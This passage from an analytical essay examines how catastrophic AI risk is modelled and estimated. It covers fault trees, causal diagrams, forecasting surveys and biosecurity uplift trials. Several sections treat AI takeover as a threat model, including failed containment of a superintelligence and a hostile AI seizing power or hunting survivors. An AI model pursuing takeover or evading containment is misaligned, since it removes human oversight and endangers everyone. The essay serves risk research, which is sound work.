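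Barrett and Baum assume, without endorsing the view, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. If permanent loss of control counted as a bad outcome, the bad outcomes would include cases where an AI with unsafe goals keeps its power but is deterred from doing anything terrible with it, and the sixth condition would drop out of the tree. If the conditions are independent and each has an 80% probability, removing the sixth would raise the risk from 26% to 33%.

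The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter far more than the probabilities. Barrett and Baum list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into an AI before it starts to improve itself: safe goals, stable goals, openness to later training, and any other measures. One might be enough, since developers could correct the goals of an AI that stays open to training. Or all four might be necessary, since safe goals are little use if they change as the AI improves itself. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the whole set fails about 6% of the time when one success is enough, and about 94% of the time when all four must work.

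Barrett and Baum therefore label this gate "AND/OR?" and suggest giving a probability to each possibility. The two are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum themselves write that containment fails if either the limits on the AI's self-improvement or the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they require both to fail. If each barrier independently fails half the time, containment fails 75% of the time under OR and 25% under AND.

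The tree contains no probabilities, which is understandable given how many it would need. The effect of encouraging safety research, one of several proposed policies, appears at 30 points. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where both authors worked, noted that the model could be used to estimate each policy's effect only if future research supplied the probabilities. Until then, the tree can show which safeguards would block a route, but not how likely that route is or whether takeover is a bigger danger than war.

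*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises a later and larger effort that mapped the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk in software that can take probability estimates. One branch of the resulting model covers futures in which a misaligned AI, or a group of AIs and people, gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Another covers futures in which nobody gains such an advantage but humans lose control to many AI systems at once. The second branch requires that the first has not happened, so their probabilities can be added without counting any future twice.

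The MTAIR model stops at what its builders regard as points of no return, so even with every probability filled in, it would estimate how likely those points are but not what happens after them. The builders assume that a misaligned project with a decisive advantage would cause an existential catastrophe, and they leave out possible recovery from a temporary loss of control. They say the model's logic is more black-and-white than they think justified, and the project's series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, presents the model as preliminary.

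Filling in the probabilities takes the most work. An event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that uses AI to extract formal probability models from written arguments. This could save much of the work of drawing the models by hand. But if an argument leaves out a shared cause, the extracted model will leave it out too, even if it matches the argument accurately.

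### Risk with and without a catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki take their split between bad endings with and without a catastrophe a step further, by writing the first part as a product:

P(bad ending) = p × (1 − Q) + P(bad ending without a catastrophe).

Here p is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the probability that humanity, after such a catastrophe, avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The formula only divides futures into those with the catastrophe and those without it, so it doesn't require independence, and it doesn't show that the catastrophe caused the bad outcome.

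Christiano's 2023 figures show how much the second term can matter. If "catastrophe" means that most people die, the 11 points of deadly takeover and the 9 points of other mass death make 20. The remaining 26 points, more than half of the total, come from takeovers that most people survive and from the other irreversible mistakes. (The 20 points also depend on Q being zero, because Christiano counted every future in which most people die as irreversibly bad.)

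Another error is to estimate Q separately for each ending and multiply the results, which can count the same bad outcome more than once. Suppose that after a catastrophe humanity has a 95% chance of avoiding extinction, an 85% chance of avoiding irreversible collapse and an 80% chance of avoiding permanent disempowerment. Multiplying these gives a Q of about 65%. But extinction also ends civilisation, and people whose civilisation has collapsed irreversibly may have no influence over its direction. If every extinction also counts as an irreversible collapse, and every irreversible collapse as permanent disempowerment, Q is 80%, and the risk after a catastrophe is 20% instead of 35%.

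Q is also a poor measure of progress, because it can fall even when the total risk falls. In the last section's example, 30 futures in 100 contained a catastrophe and 9 of those ended badly, so Q was 70%. Suppose a programme prevents 20 of the catastrophes, only 2 of which would have ended badly, and those 20 futures then go well. Of the 10 catastrophes left, 7 end badly, so Q is now 30%. This could suggest that humanity had become worse at recovering, although the total risk has fallen by 2 percentage points. Sienicki and Sienicki warn about this effect and recommend comparing the combined risk instead.

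### What a "strong" arrow means

Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting and estimation, avoided these calculations in a diagram called the AI Transition Model. It runs from "root factors" through "ultimate scenarios" to "ultimate outcomes". Gooen renamed accident risk "AI takeover" and misuse risk "human-caused catastrophe", and split systemic risk into several parts, chiefly long-term lock-in. Arrows between the boxes are labeled with their strength. These are the arrows relevant to this comparison:

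| Scenario | Arrow to existential catastrophe | Arrow to long-term trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Strong | Strong |
| Human-caused catastrophe | Strong | None |
| Long-term lock-in | None | Strong, of mixed sign |

The labels in the table can't be used to rank the three scenarios, because every arrow is strong. Takeover has two arrows, but that doesn't necessarily make it the worst. Existential catastrophe, on the usual definitions, already means losing most of the long-term future, so the second arrow may largely repeat the first.

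It isn't clear what "strong" measures, either. In the last section's invented example, takeover raised the probability of a bad outcome by 60 percentage points and catastrophe by about 5.7. Only takeover qualifies if "strong" means an effect strength of at least 20 points, but both qualify if it means a contribution of at least one point to the total risk. "Strong" could also mean that the person who drew the arrow was confident that there is some effect.

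The lock-in arrow is also hard to interpret because lock-in can make the future better or worse. Suppose that half of all lock-ins make the future 40% more valuable and the other half make it 40% less valuable. The average effect is zero, yet "strong" would be a fair description of either half. The arrow supports the claim that a lot depends on what gets locked in, but not the claim that preventing lock-in would improve the future. To support that second claim, the diagram would need separate boxes for good and bad lock-ins.

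A missing arrow deserves as much suspicion as a strong one, because leaving an arrow out of a formal causal diagram means that one thing has no direct effect on the other, which is a much stronger claim than saying the effect is weak. Gooen's diagram has no arrow from lock-in to existential catastrophe, but another page of the same site lists lock-in under existential catastrophe. They could both be right if the term has different meanings on the two pages. A permanent regime that wasted most of humanity's potential would be an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, but not under one that covers only extinction or collapse.

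Gooen called the diagram an early draft and said that Claude, Anthropic's language model, had generated most of the lines, which could use more work. The arrows don't come from a survey or a calculation, and the four "strong" labels are not four separate expert judgements, but the diagram is useful as a list of what to estimate. Gooen had also tried ending it with the risk of catastrophe before the transition to advanced AI and the expected value of the future after it. Those two would be easier to combine because, if a catastrophe leaves nothing of value, one can multiply the chance of getting through the transition by the expected value of what follows.

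Readers can check a label like "strong" only if it comes with a scale, a baseline and a stated outcome. For example, "takeover has a strong effect on existential catastrophe" could become "a takeover before 2100 would raise the probability of human extinction by at least 20 percentage points, compared with the same futures if someone had prevented the takeover". Other forecasters can dispute a claim this specific, and arithmetic alone can sometimes show that it conflicts with a forecaster's other estimates. Suppose someone gives a human-caused catastrophe a probability of 30%, calls its effect on extinction strong on this scale, and puts the total risk of extinction at 5%. Even if every extinction followed such a catastrophe, only one catastrophe in six could end in extinction. The effect could then be at most about 17 points, which is below the 20-point threshold for "strong", so at least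 one of the three judgements has to change.

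## What it means for AI to increase human-caused catastrophe

Gooen's arrows start from the scenarios, but for human-caused catastrophe we first have to ask how much AI raises the chance of the scenario itself. People can cause such disasters without AI, so AI accounts for only part of the danger. To estimate that part, we need some idea of how often these disasters would happen anyway. Whether humanity would recover from them is a separate question.

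### Four claims that sound alike

If terrorists killed a million people with an engineered virus, and the police found that the terrorists had been using a chatbot, many people would blame AI, but they could mean any of four things by that.

AI is involved in an attack if the attackers used it at all, even to translate their emails. As AI becomes a normal part of most work, it will be involved in nearly every disaster, just as electricity is now.

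AI was necessary for an attack if the attack would have failed, or never begun, without it. This claim is only about that particular attack. Taking the AI away might still have saved nobody, because the attackers could have used another weapon, as in the case of the king and the two assassins.

AI increases the risk of human-caused catastrophe if such a catastrophe is more likely with AI than without it. This can be true even when nobody can identify a particular disaster that would not have happened without AI. If AI raises a typical group's chance of causing a disaster from 10% to 20%, then 100 attempts lead to about 20 disasters instead of 10, but no investigator could say which ten were the extra ones.

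Finally, AI made the catastrophe worse if the attack would have happened anyway but would have killed fewer people.

The answers can be far apart. Suppose, for example, that the chance of a catastrophe this century is 12% with AI and would be 10% without it.

| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| All catastrophes, with AI | 12 |
| Those in which AI was involved | 9 |
| Those in which the attack needed AI | 6 |
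| All catastrophes, without AI | 10 |
| Increase due to AI | 2 |

AI is involved in three-quarters of the catastrophes and necessary for half of the attacks, but it increases the risk by only 2 points. In one of the six points where the attack needed AI, the attackers would otherwise have caused a catastrophe by other means, so AI adds five points of new risk. It also removes three points, for instance by helping doctors to stop a pandemic early or helping governments to avoid a war. In general,

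net increase = P(catastrophe with AI) − P(catastrophe without AI) = risk that AI adds − risk that AI removes.

If AI removed six percentage points instead of three, the total would fall to 9%. AI would then make the world safer overall, even though two-thirds of the attacks that ended in catastrophe could not have happened without it.

The severity of catastrophes has to be calculated separately from their probability. Suppose the average catastrophe in this example would kill 1 billion people without AI and 1.5 billion with it. Expected deaths rise by 80%, from 100 million to 180 million, although a catastrophe is only 20% more likely. Surveys that define a catastrophe by its death toll don't fully separate severity from probability. If AI turns an attack that would have killed 8% of humanity into one that kills 12%, the attack becomes a catastrophe under a 10% threshold, although the number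 of attacks is the same.

### Choosing a baseline

Nobody can observe the present world without AI, so researchers have to choose another baseline. Experimenters compare people who have AI with people who have only the internet. Forecasters compare a future in which AI passes some test with the future they expect, or a future of rapid progress with one of slow progress. These comparisons answer different questions, so their results can't be compared directly. Experts whom the Federation of American Scientists (2026) consulted about AI and biology also warned that credible baselines are hard to set, partly because biological data are uncertain and partly because so much laboratory know-how is unwritten.

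Most of the evidence covers how AI adds to risk, not how it reduces it. A trial can measure uplift, which is how much more a would-be attacker can do with AI than without it. Such a trial can't measure how much AI helps people watch for outbreaks, develop vaccines or repair software. Only estimates of total risk include those benefits, and few researchers have asked for such estimates. So measured uplift is evidence that AI adds some risk, but it doesn't settle whether total risk goes up.

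### What AI did for 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the summer of 2025 by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial is the largest public experiment of its kind. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together model the construction of a virus. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, had the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

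Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to rule out that the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

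Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further through each task's steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, once they knew that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Even so, 1.4 seems a better summary than no effect. The upper limit also makes a fivefold improvement from mid-2025 models look unlikely.

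Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Almost all of them expected more beginners to finish than did. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was 12% finishing without AI and 27% with it. The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, because they greatly overestimated how well beginners would do. But they also expected AI to help least in proportional terms, raising the completion rate by a factor of about 1.3, which is close to the pooled estimate of 1.4.

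The disappointing result has two main explanations, with different implications for later models. One is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, and people who used the models more did no better on the one task where Hong and colleagues could test this. If this is the main obstacle, better models may make little difference.

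The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, looked at one task that depended on a choice participants could make at a computer before doing any practical work. Of the 60 people with AI who got as far as this choice, the original analysis had counted 56 as choosing correctly. From the participants' notebooks, Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that only 29 had used a combination that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 21% of 56 but 41% of 29, so the practical part may have been easier for beginners than it had seemed.

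The 41% may make them look better than they are, since the people who recognised good advice were probably also more capable. But the reanalysis does weaken the case for treating hands-on skill as a permanent barrier, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard.

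Neither article is a new trial, and better advice on a computer need not mean more success at the bench. The forecasters, once they knew the 2025 results, expected only 7% of people with AI to finish if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. I would not put much weight on those figures*—*

the same group had just overestimated AI's help in the laboratory, and an earlier group had badly underestimated how soon AI would match experts on written tests.

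### From laboratory skill to epidemics

That earlier group took part in a 2025 study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% on the assumption that AI had matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments in a written test.

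Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. When the institute and SecureBio ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached that level by April 2025.

There are two reasons to doubt that the risk had already risen fivefold. First, the 0.3% is what experts expected overall, allowing for some chance that the capability would arrive in time. If they gave that a 10% chance, for example, their forecast for a world without the capability would have to be about 0.17%, since 10% × 1.5% + 90% × 0.17% comes to about 0.3%. The gap between the forecasts with and without the capability would then be more than fivefold. Second, some of the gap may not be an effect of the capability, because a world in which AI passes this test early is probably one in which AI is advancing quickly in many other ways.

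The later survey is a partial check. By then AI had passed the virology test, yet the median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, because they had different participants and the later one also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, but a fivefold increase should still have been visible. Either the forecasters reacted slowly to the news, or people who imagine AI passing a test picture something more dangerous than a model that has merely passed it. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) is about the same gap between what biosecurity tests measure and real-world risk.

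In the 2025 study, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With safeguards, the estimate fell to 0.4%. AI companies would have to protect their models against users who try to get around the safety rules, and the law would have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The Forecasting Research Institute describes this as close to cancelling the increase from AI, since the estimate without the new AI capability was 0.3%. That is right for total risk, but screening would also stop attackers who don't use AI. With screening and no new AI capability, the risk might have been well below 0.3%, in which case AI would still be adding more than 0.1 points. The model protections also came with a requirement that the most advanced models stay closed, and a company can't take back a model's weights,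 the numbers that make it work, once it has published them.

Parry and colleagues asked more directly how skill relates to risk. They had forecasters imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial using newer models, with a range of possible results.

| Success rate with AI in the imagined trial | Median yearly risk of a large outbreak |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold rise in novices' success rate, from 5% to 25%, came with roughly a doubling of the risk. The relationship is close to linear, with each 10-point rise in success adding a little over 0.2 percentage points of risk. Extending the line back to a success rate of zero leaves a risk of about 0.2%, which suggests that most of the original 0.3% had little to do with novices. This makes sense because the forecasters' definition of "human-caused" included laboratory accidents, and skilled people and governments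 can cause outbreaks too. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply the whole risk by a novice's uplift.

Learning the real results made only a modest difference. Of the 65 forecasters who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, sets out the steps between skill and deaths explicitly. The model covers only epidemics that individuals or very small groups cause on purpose:

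expected deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D.

A is the number of people with enough education and money to make an attempt. L is the share of them who could make a virus in a laboratory. O is the share of those who could also get past practical obstacles such as the police, and R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the probability that a release becomes an epidemic, and D is the number of deaths if it does. Leaving out D gives the yearly probability of an epidemic.

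A laboratory trial can provide evidence only about L. Active Site, for instance, supplied the laboratory and the materials, so its participants never faced the obstacles in O. The number of deaths added by a rise in L also depends on all the other factors.

Righetti considers an AI that increases by 10 percentage points the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps plan an attack. With no new safeguards, the yearly probability of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

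In the model, the number of people capable of such an attack grows about elevenfold, but the probability of an epidemic grows only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have less scientific training, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try. R, which represents how likely capable people are to try, is one of the model's weakest estimates, since hardly anyone has ever attempted such an attack and experts disagree about how many would.

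Righetti's estimates are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI capabilities and 0.15% to 13% with them. Most of the uncertainty is about factors common to both cases, so the overlap between the ranges doesn't imply that the capabilities might make no difference. If E is lower than Righetti thinks, both probabilities fall and the ratio between them stays the same. The sevenfold increase is therefore somewhat more certain than either probability, though it still depends on how many newly capable people would try.

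The Active Site result doesn't meet Righetti's condition, since people with AI did slightly worse than people without it. But the result doesn't quite rule the condition out, because the upper end of the trial's range, 2.62 times the internet group's 6.6%, would be a success rate of about 17%, nearly 11 points higher. However, the trial's tasks were simpler than making a virus from start to finish, and the relevant question by late 2026 is what newer models can do.

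These studies are also not separate confirmations of each other. Righetti used the 2025 expert survey as an input to the model and was a senior author on the trial. The estimates of a fivefold and a sevenfold increase draw on many of the same people's judgements.

### AI's share of catastrophe is not AI's effect

An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is thousands of times smaller than the disasters that most writers on humanity's long-run future have in mind. Participants in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, estimated the probability of a catastrophe closer to that scale, in which more than 10% of the people alive (over 800 million) die within five years. They gave these estimates in the survey's ninth wave, between May 19 and June 10, 2026.

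They did so for two possible worlds. With slow progress, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. With rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. These are the median expert forecasts for an AI-related catastrophe, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| By the end of | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
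| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These figures combine human misuse of AI with AI takeover. If AI systems killed a billion people while seizing power, that would count just as much as a war between states that use AI weapons. Human-caused catastrophe could therefore account for anything from a small fraction to nearly all of the 8-point rise by 2100.

The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median was 15% with rapid progress. The institute calculated the ratio of AI-related risk to total risk for each expert. The median was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

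AI's share of catastrophes can rise while the total risk stays the same. If the total were 15% in both worlds, and rapid progress only meant that people fought the same wars with AI weapons, AI's share could still go from 30% to 67% without any increase in danger. The two shares therefore don't imply that AI raises the risk of catastrophe by 67%, or by the 37 points between them.

The institute's summary doesn't give the total with slow progress, but we can estimate it. If 2% is about 30% of the total, the total is about 7%. This estimate is rough, because a median of ratios need not equal the ratio of two medians.

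A second set of figures supports the 7% estimate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the same panel's forecasts without any assumption about the pace of progress, which are 5% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 10% for one from any cause. The 5-point difference is the same as with rapid progress (15% minus 10%). If the difference is also 5 points with slow progress, the total risk in that case is again 7%.

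On these figures, rapid progress roughly doubles the total risk, from about 7% to 15%. The risk of AI-related catastrophe rises fivefold, but the total rises less because much of the risk has nothing to do with AI. Experts call 67% of the risk in the rapid world AI-related, but only about 53% (8 of the 15 points) is due to the faster progress. The rest of that 67% would exist in the slow world too.

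The experts' medians put the risk from other causes at 5 points whether AI progress is slow or rapid. If they expected advanced AI to prevent many pandemics and wars, that risk should be lower with rapid progress. They may think that AI's protective effects are small, or that faster progress creates as many dangers elsewhere as it removes. They may also have started with the AI risk and added a standard amount for everything else, in which case the 5 points don't reflect an estimate of how AI changes other risks.

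The experts' written reasons suggest that they also understood "AI-related" differently. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right. Because the first argument is about whether AI would be involved, the two groups could agree on how much AI increases the risk and still report very different shares.

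The slow world also includes AI. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argues that even the panel's slowest scenario describes something close to artificial general intelligence by 2030. The panel's own description, a capable assistant, sounds more modest, but the criticism is partly fair because the gap between the two worlds measures only the effect of faster progress. The effect of having AI at all could be larger, if even the slow world is more dangerous than one without AI, or smaller, if modest AI makes the world safer.

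The institute also collects forecasts from AI models, which it says approach superforecasters in accuracy. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models was 12.3% for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for one from any cause. Both figures are at least about twice the experts'. AI's share of the total risk is 65%, almost the same as in the experts' forecasts for rapid progress. These forecasts also can't show how much AI increases the risk, because there is no forecast for a world with less AI.

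### War and cyberattack

The evidence on whether AI makes war more likely consists mostly of arguments about mechanisms, because controlled experiments are impossible. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes several mechanisms. A government might fight sooner if it believed that whoever leads in AI will soon dominate everyone else, because waiting would mean losing. Automated systems might misread an enemy's actions and escalate a crisis before anyone could intervene. AI might also weaken nuclear deterrence, or speed up the development of weapons more destructive than nuclear ones.

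The first two mechanisms make war more likely, while new weapons mainly make it deadlier. Deadlier weapons could make war less likely, since governments may be more reluctant to start a war that would destroy them too. If AI halved the chance of a great war but tripled the deaths it would cause, expected deaths would still rise by half. The same technology can also either raise or lower the chance of war. A system that analyses warning data could raise a false alarm, or it could identify one that a tired officer had believed.

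Martin considers war the biggest threat among the kinds of AI misuse, with high severity and moderate plausibility, but says the underlying scores come from initial intuition rather than rigorous evidence. Cremades (2026) describes a study in the journal *One Earth* that ranks AI in nuclear weapons systems first among 15 emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe. This is some evidence that specialists are worried, but the ranking doesn't include probabilities, so even the top item may be unlikely. AI could plausibly increase the risk of nuclear war, but I know of no good way to estimate by how much.

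For cyberattacks, we can make the comparison that was missing for catastrophes, between forecast totals under slow and rapid AI progress, though the figures cover ordinary crime. The FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses in 2025. The median LEAP expert expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Losses would more than triple with rapid progress, but more than half of that increase is expected even with slow progress. The effect of faster progress is therefore $24 billion, or about 52%.

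Fraud on this scale doesn't threaten civilisation, and a forecast about fraud is weak evidence about attacks on power grids or water supplies. A LEAP question about events in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is more relevant. The median expert gives a 62% chance that at least one such event will happen by 2050, and participants most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure. The same experts give only a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then.

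Another survey seems to contradict this, but its results aren't directly comparable. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the paper on the same survey, reports that five kinds stayed above 10% even with practical countermeasures, including weapons and cyberattacks. But the five also include inequality and unemployment, so "catastrophic" can hardly mean hundreds of millions of deaths here. The survey also didn't estimate how many of the same harms would occur without AI, so its percentages don't measure how much AI adds to the risk.

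## How often a human-caused catastrophe would ruin the long-run future

A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion people alive. It would ruin the long-run future only if the survivors also died, never managed to rebuild, or rebuilt a much worse world. Nearly all the forecasts concern extinction, which is the narrowest of these outcomes and the easiest to define. The other two are probably more likely, but hardly anyone has estimated their probability.

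### From the first deaths to the last survivor

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with a defence that usually holds. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from growing to a global scale, and resilience keeps enough people alive to recover if it does. The probability that a particular danger causes extinction is then

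p = c × g × e.

Here c is the probability that the danger gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that this catastrophe becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

One of their examples is a terrorist group that releases an engineered virus. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance by 2100 of a release that causes a serious outbreak, a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, and a 1% chance that such a catastrophe kills everyone. The probability of extinction is then 20% × 10% × 1%, or 0.02%. Halving any factor halves the result, so cutting the chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone from 1% to 0.5% reduces the risk as much as cutting the chance of a serious outbreak from 20% to 10%.

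An estimate of e based on an average virus would be too low, because the viruses that cause global catastrophes are more likely to have long incubation periods. A long incubation period lets a virus spread before anyone notices, and helps it reach remote places before they shut themselves off. If 10% of engineered viruses have long incubation periods, and half of the outbreaks they cause become global compared with 5% of other outbreaks, the long-incubation viruses cause just over half of all global outbreaks.

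To kill everyone directly, a disaster has to reach submarine crews, isolated peoples and anyone in a shelter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues see three ways this could happen: the danger could be everywhere at once, like a toxin that fills the atmosphere; it could travel with people, like a virus; or somebody could hunt down the survivors. A disaster can also kill everyone indirectly, by ruining the environment people live in or destroying an ability they need in the long run. A nuclear war, for example, might end humanity through a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sunlight and crops fail. People might also survive a nuclear war but never recover, and then die out in a later disaster that an advanced society could easily have avoided.

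Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define a global catastrophe as a disaster severe enough to threaten the future of civilisation. Forecasters usually use a lower threshold, the death of a tenth of humanity. Many disasters that kill that many people would not threaten the future of civilisation, so the chance of extinction after a tenth of humanity has died should be smaller than e.

### What 169 forecasters expected

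The Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts for both ends of this step in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts first made their own forecasts, then joined teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. Because nobody can check forecasts for 2100 for decades, the institute rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good explanations. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much.

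As in the LEAP survey, a catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive died within five years. Extinction meant that the population fell below 5,000. Such a catastrophe may never have happened. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death killed perhaps a fifth of the world's population, but over several decades.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI forecasts come from Hadshar, the nuclear forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the biorisk forecasts from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* The experts in each row specialize in that row's subject.

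| Cause | Superforecasters: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio | Experts: catastrophe | Extinction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% | 8% | 0.55% | 6.9% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.25% | 3% | 1% | 33% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% | 0.85% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

The ratio of the extinction forecast to the catastrophe forecast is roughly the probability that a disaster on this scale would go on to kill almost everyone, since the population could hardly fall below 5,000 by 2100 without such a disaster. For engineered and natural pathogens together, the superforecasters' ratio is about 0.7%.

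By the superforecasters' estimates, nuclear weapons are nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity but only about a fifth as likely to kill everyone. Ranking the two by their chance of causing a catastrophe would therefore put them in the wrong order for extinction risk.

The AI ratio is a poor guide to human-caused catastrophe, though, because the AI forecasts cover takeover as well as misuse. Suppose catastrophes caused by AI misuse end in extinction 1.25% of the time, the rate the superforecasters expect for engineered pathogens. If takeovers make up half of all AI catastrophes, about a third of takeovers must end in extinction to produce the overall ratio of 18%. If takeovers make up a quarter, about two-thirds of them must. A hostile AI could look for survivors and anticipate their plans to hide, which may be why the ratio is so much higher for AI than for nuclear weapons.

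Adding the risks from nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, and ignoring any overlap, gives a rough figure for human-caused catastrophes excluding AI. The superforecasters' forecasts add up to a 4.8% chance of catastrophe and a 0.084% chance of extinction, so about one catastrophe in 57 would end in extinction. The experts' forecasts add up to 11% and 1.55%, or about one in seven.

Nearly two-thirds of that 1.55% comes from the answers of seven biosecurity experts. Fourteen entered the tournament, but only half answered the final survey on pathogens. The organisers kept these questions out of the main tournament because they feared that discussing them would give someone dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend an answer. Williams suggests that some of the experts may have been thinking of an AI that releases a pathogen. If so, their ratio of 33% also includes some takeovers.

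The nuclear weapons experts' estimates differed from the superforecasters' by a factor of two for catastrophe, but by a factor of about seven for extinction. Much of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen after a war, particularly nuclear winter. Some forecasters argued that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody would attack the Arctic tundra or remote Pacific islands. Others thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter. Climate models can't settle this yet, because their results depend on how many weapons explode, where, and in what season, and nobody has been able to test the models against a real nuclear war.

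All of these ratios are fragile. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did best at reciprocal scoring, the AI ratio was about 5%, and among the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, it was 8%. The ratios also depend on the deadline. For nuclear weapons, the superforecasters' ratio rises from 0.2% by 2030 to 1.9% by 2100. They may expect later wars to be deadlier, but the 2030 ratio would also exclude a slow extinction that followed a war in 2029. The 2100 ratios likewise exclude extinctions that begin with a catastrophe this century but are completed in the next.

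The superforecasters' separate answers don't quite fit together either. Their median was 9.05% for a catastrophe from any cause and 1% for extinction. The named causes, including natural disasters such as asteroids, account for about 8 percentage points of the catastrophe figure but only 0.47 of the extinction figure. Taken literally, this means half of the remaining catastrophes would end in extinction, which is hard to believe of unnamed dangers. But medians don't have to add up, and people find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a parallel survey of the public, described in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people gave estimates of extinction about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The institute's staff expected the question format to affect tournament participants less, but did not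 test this.

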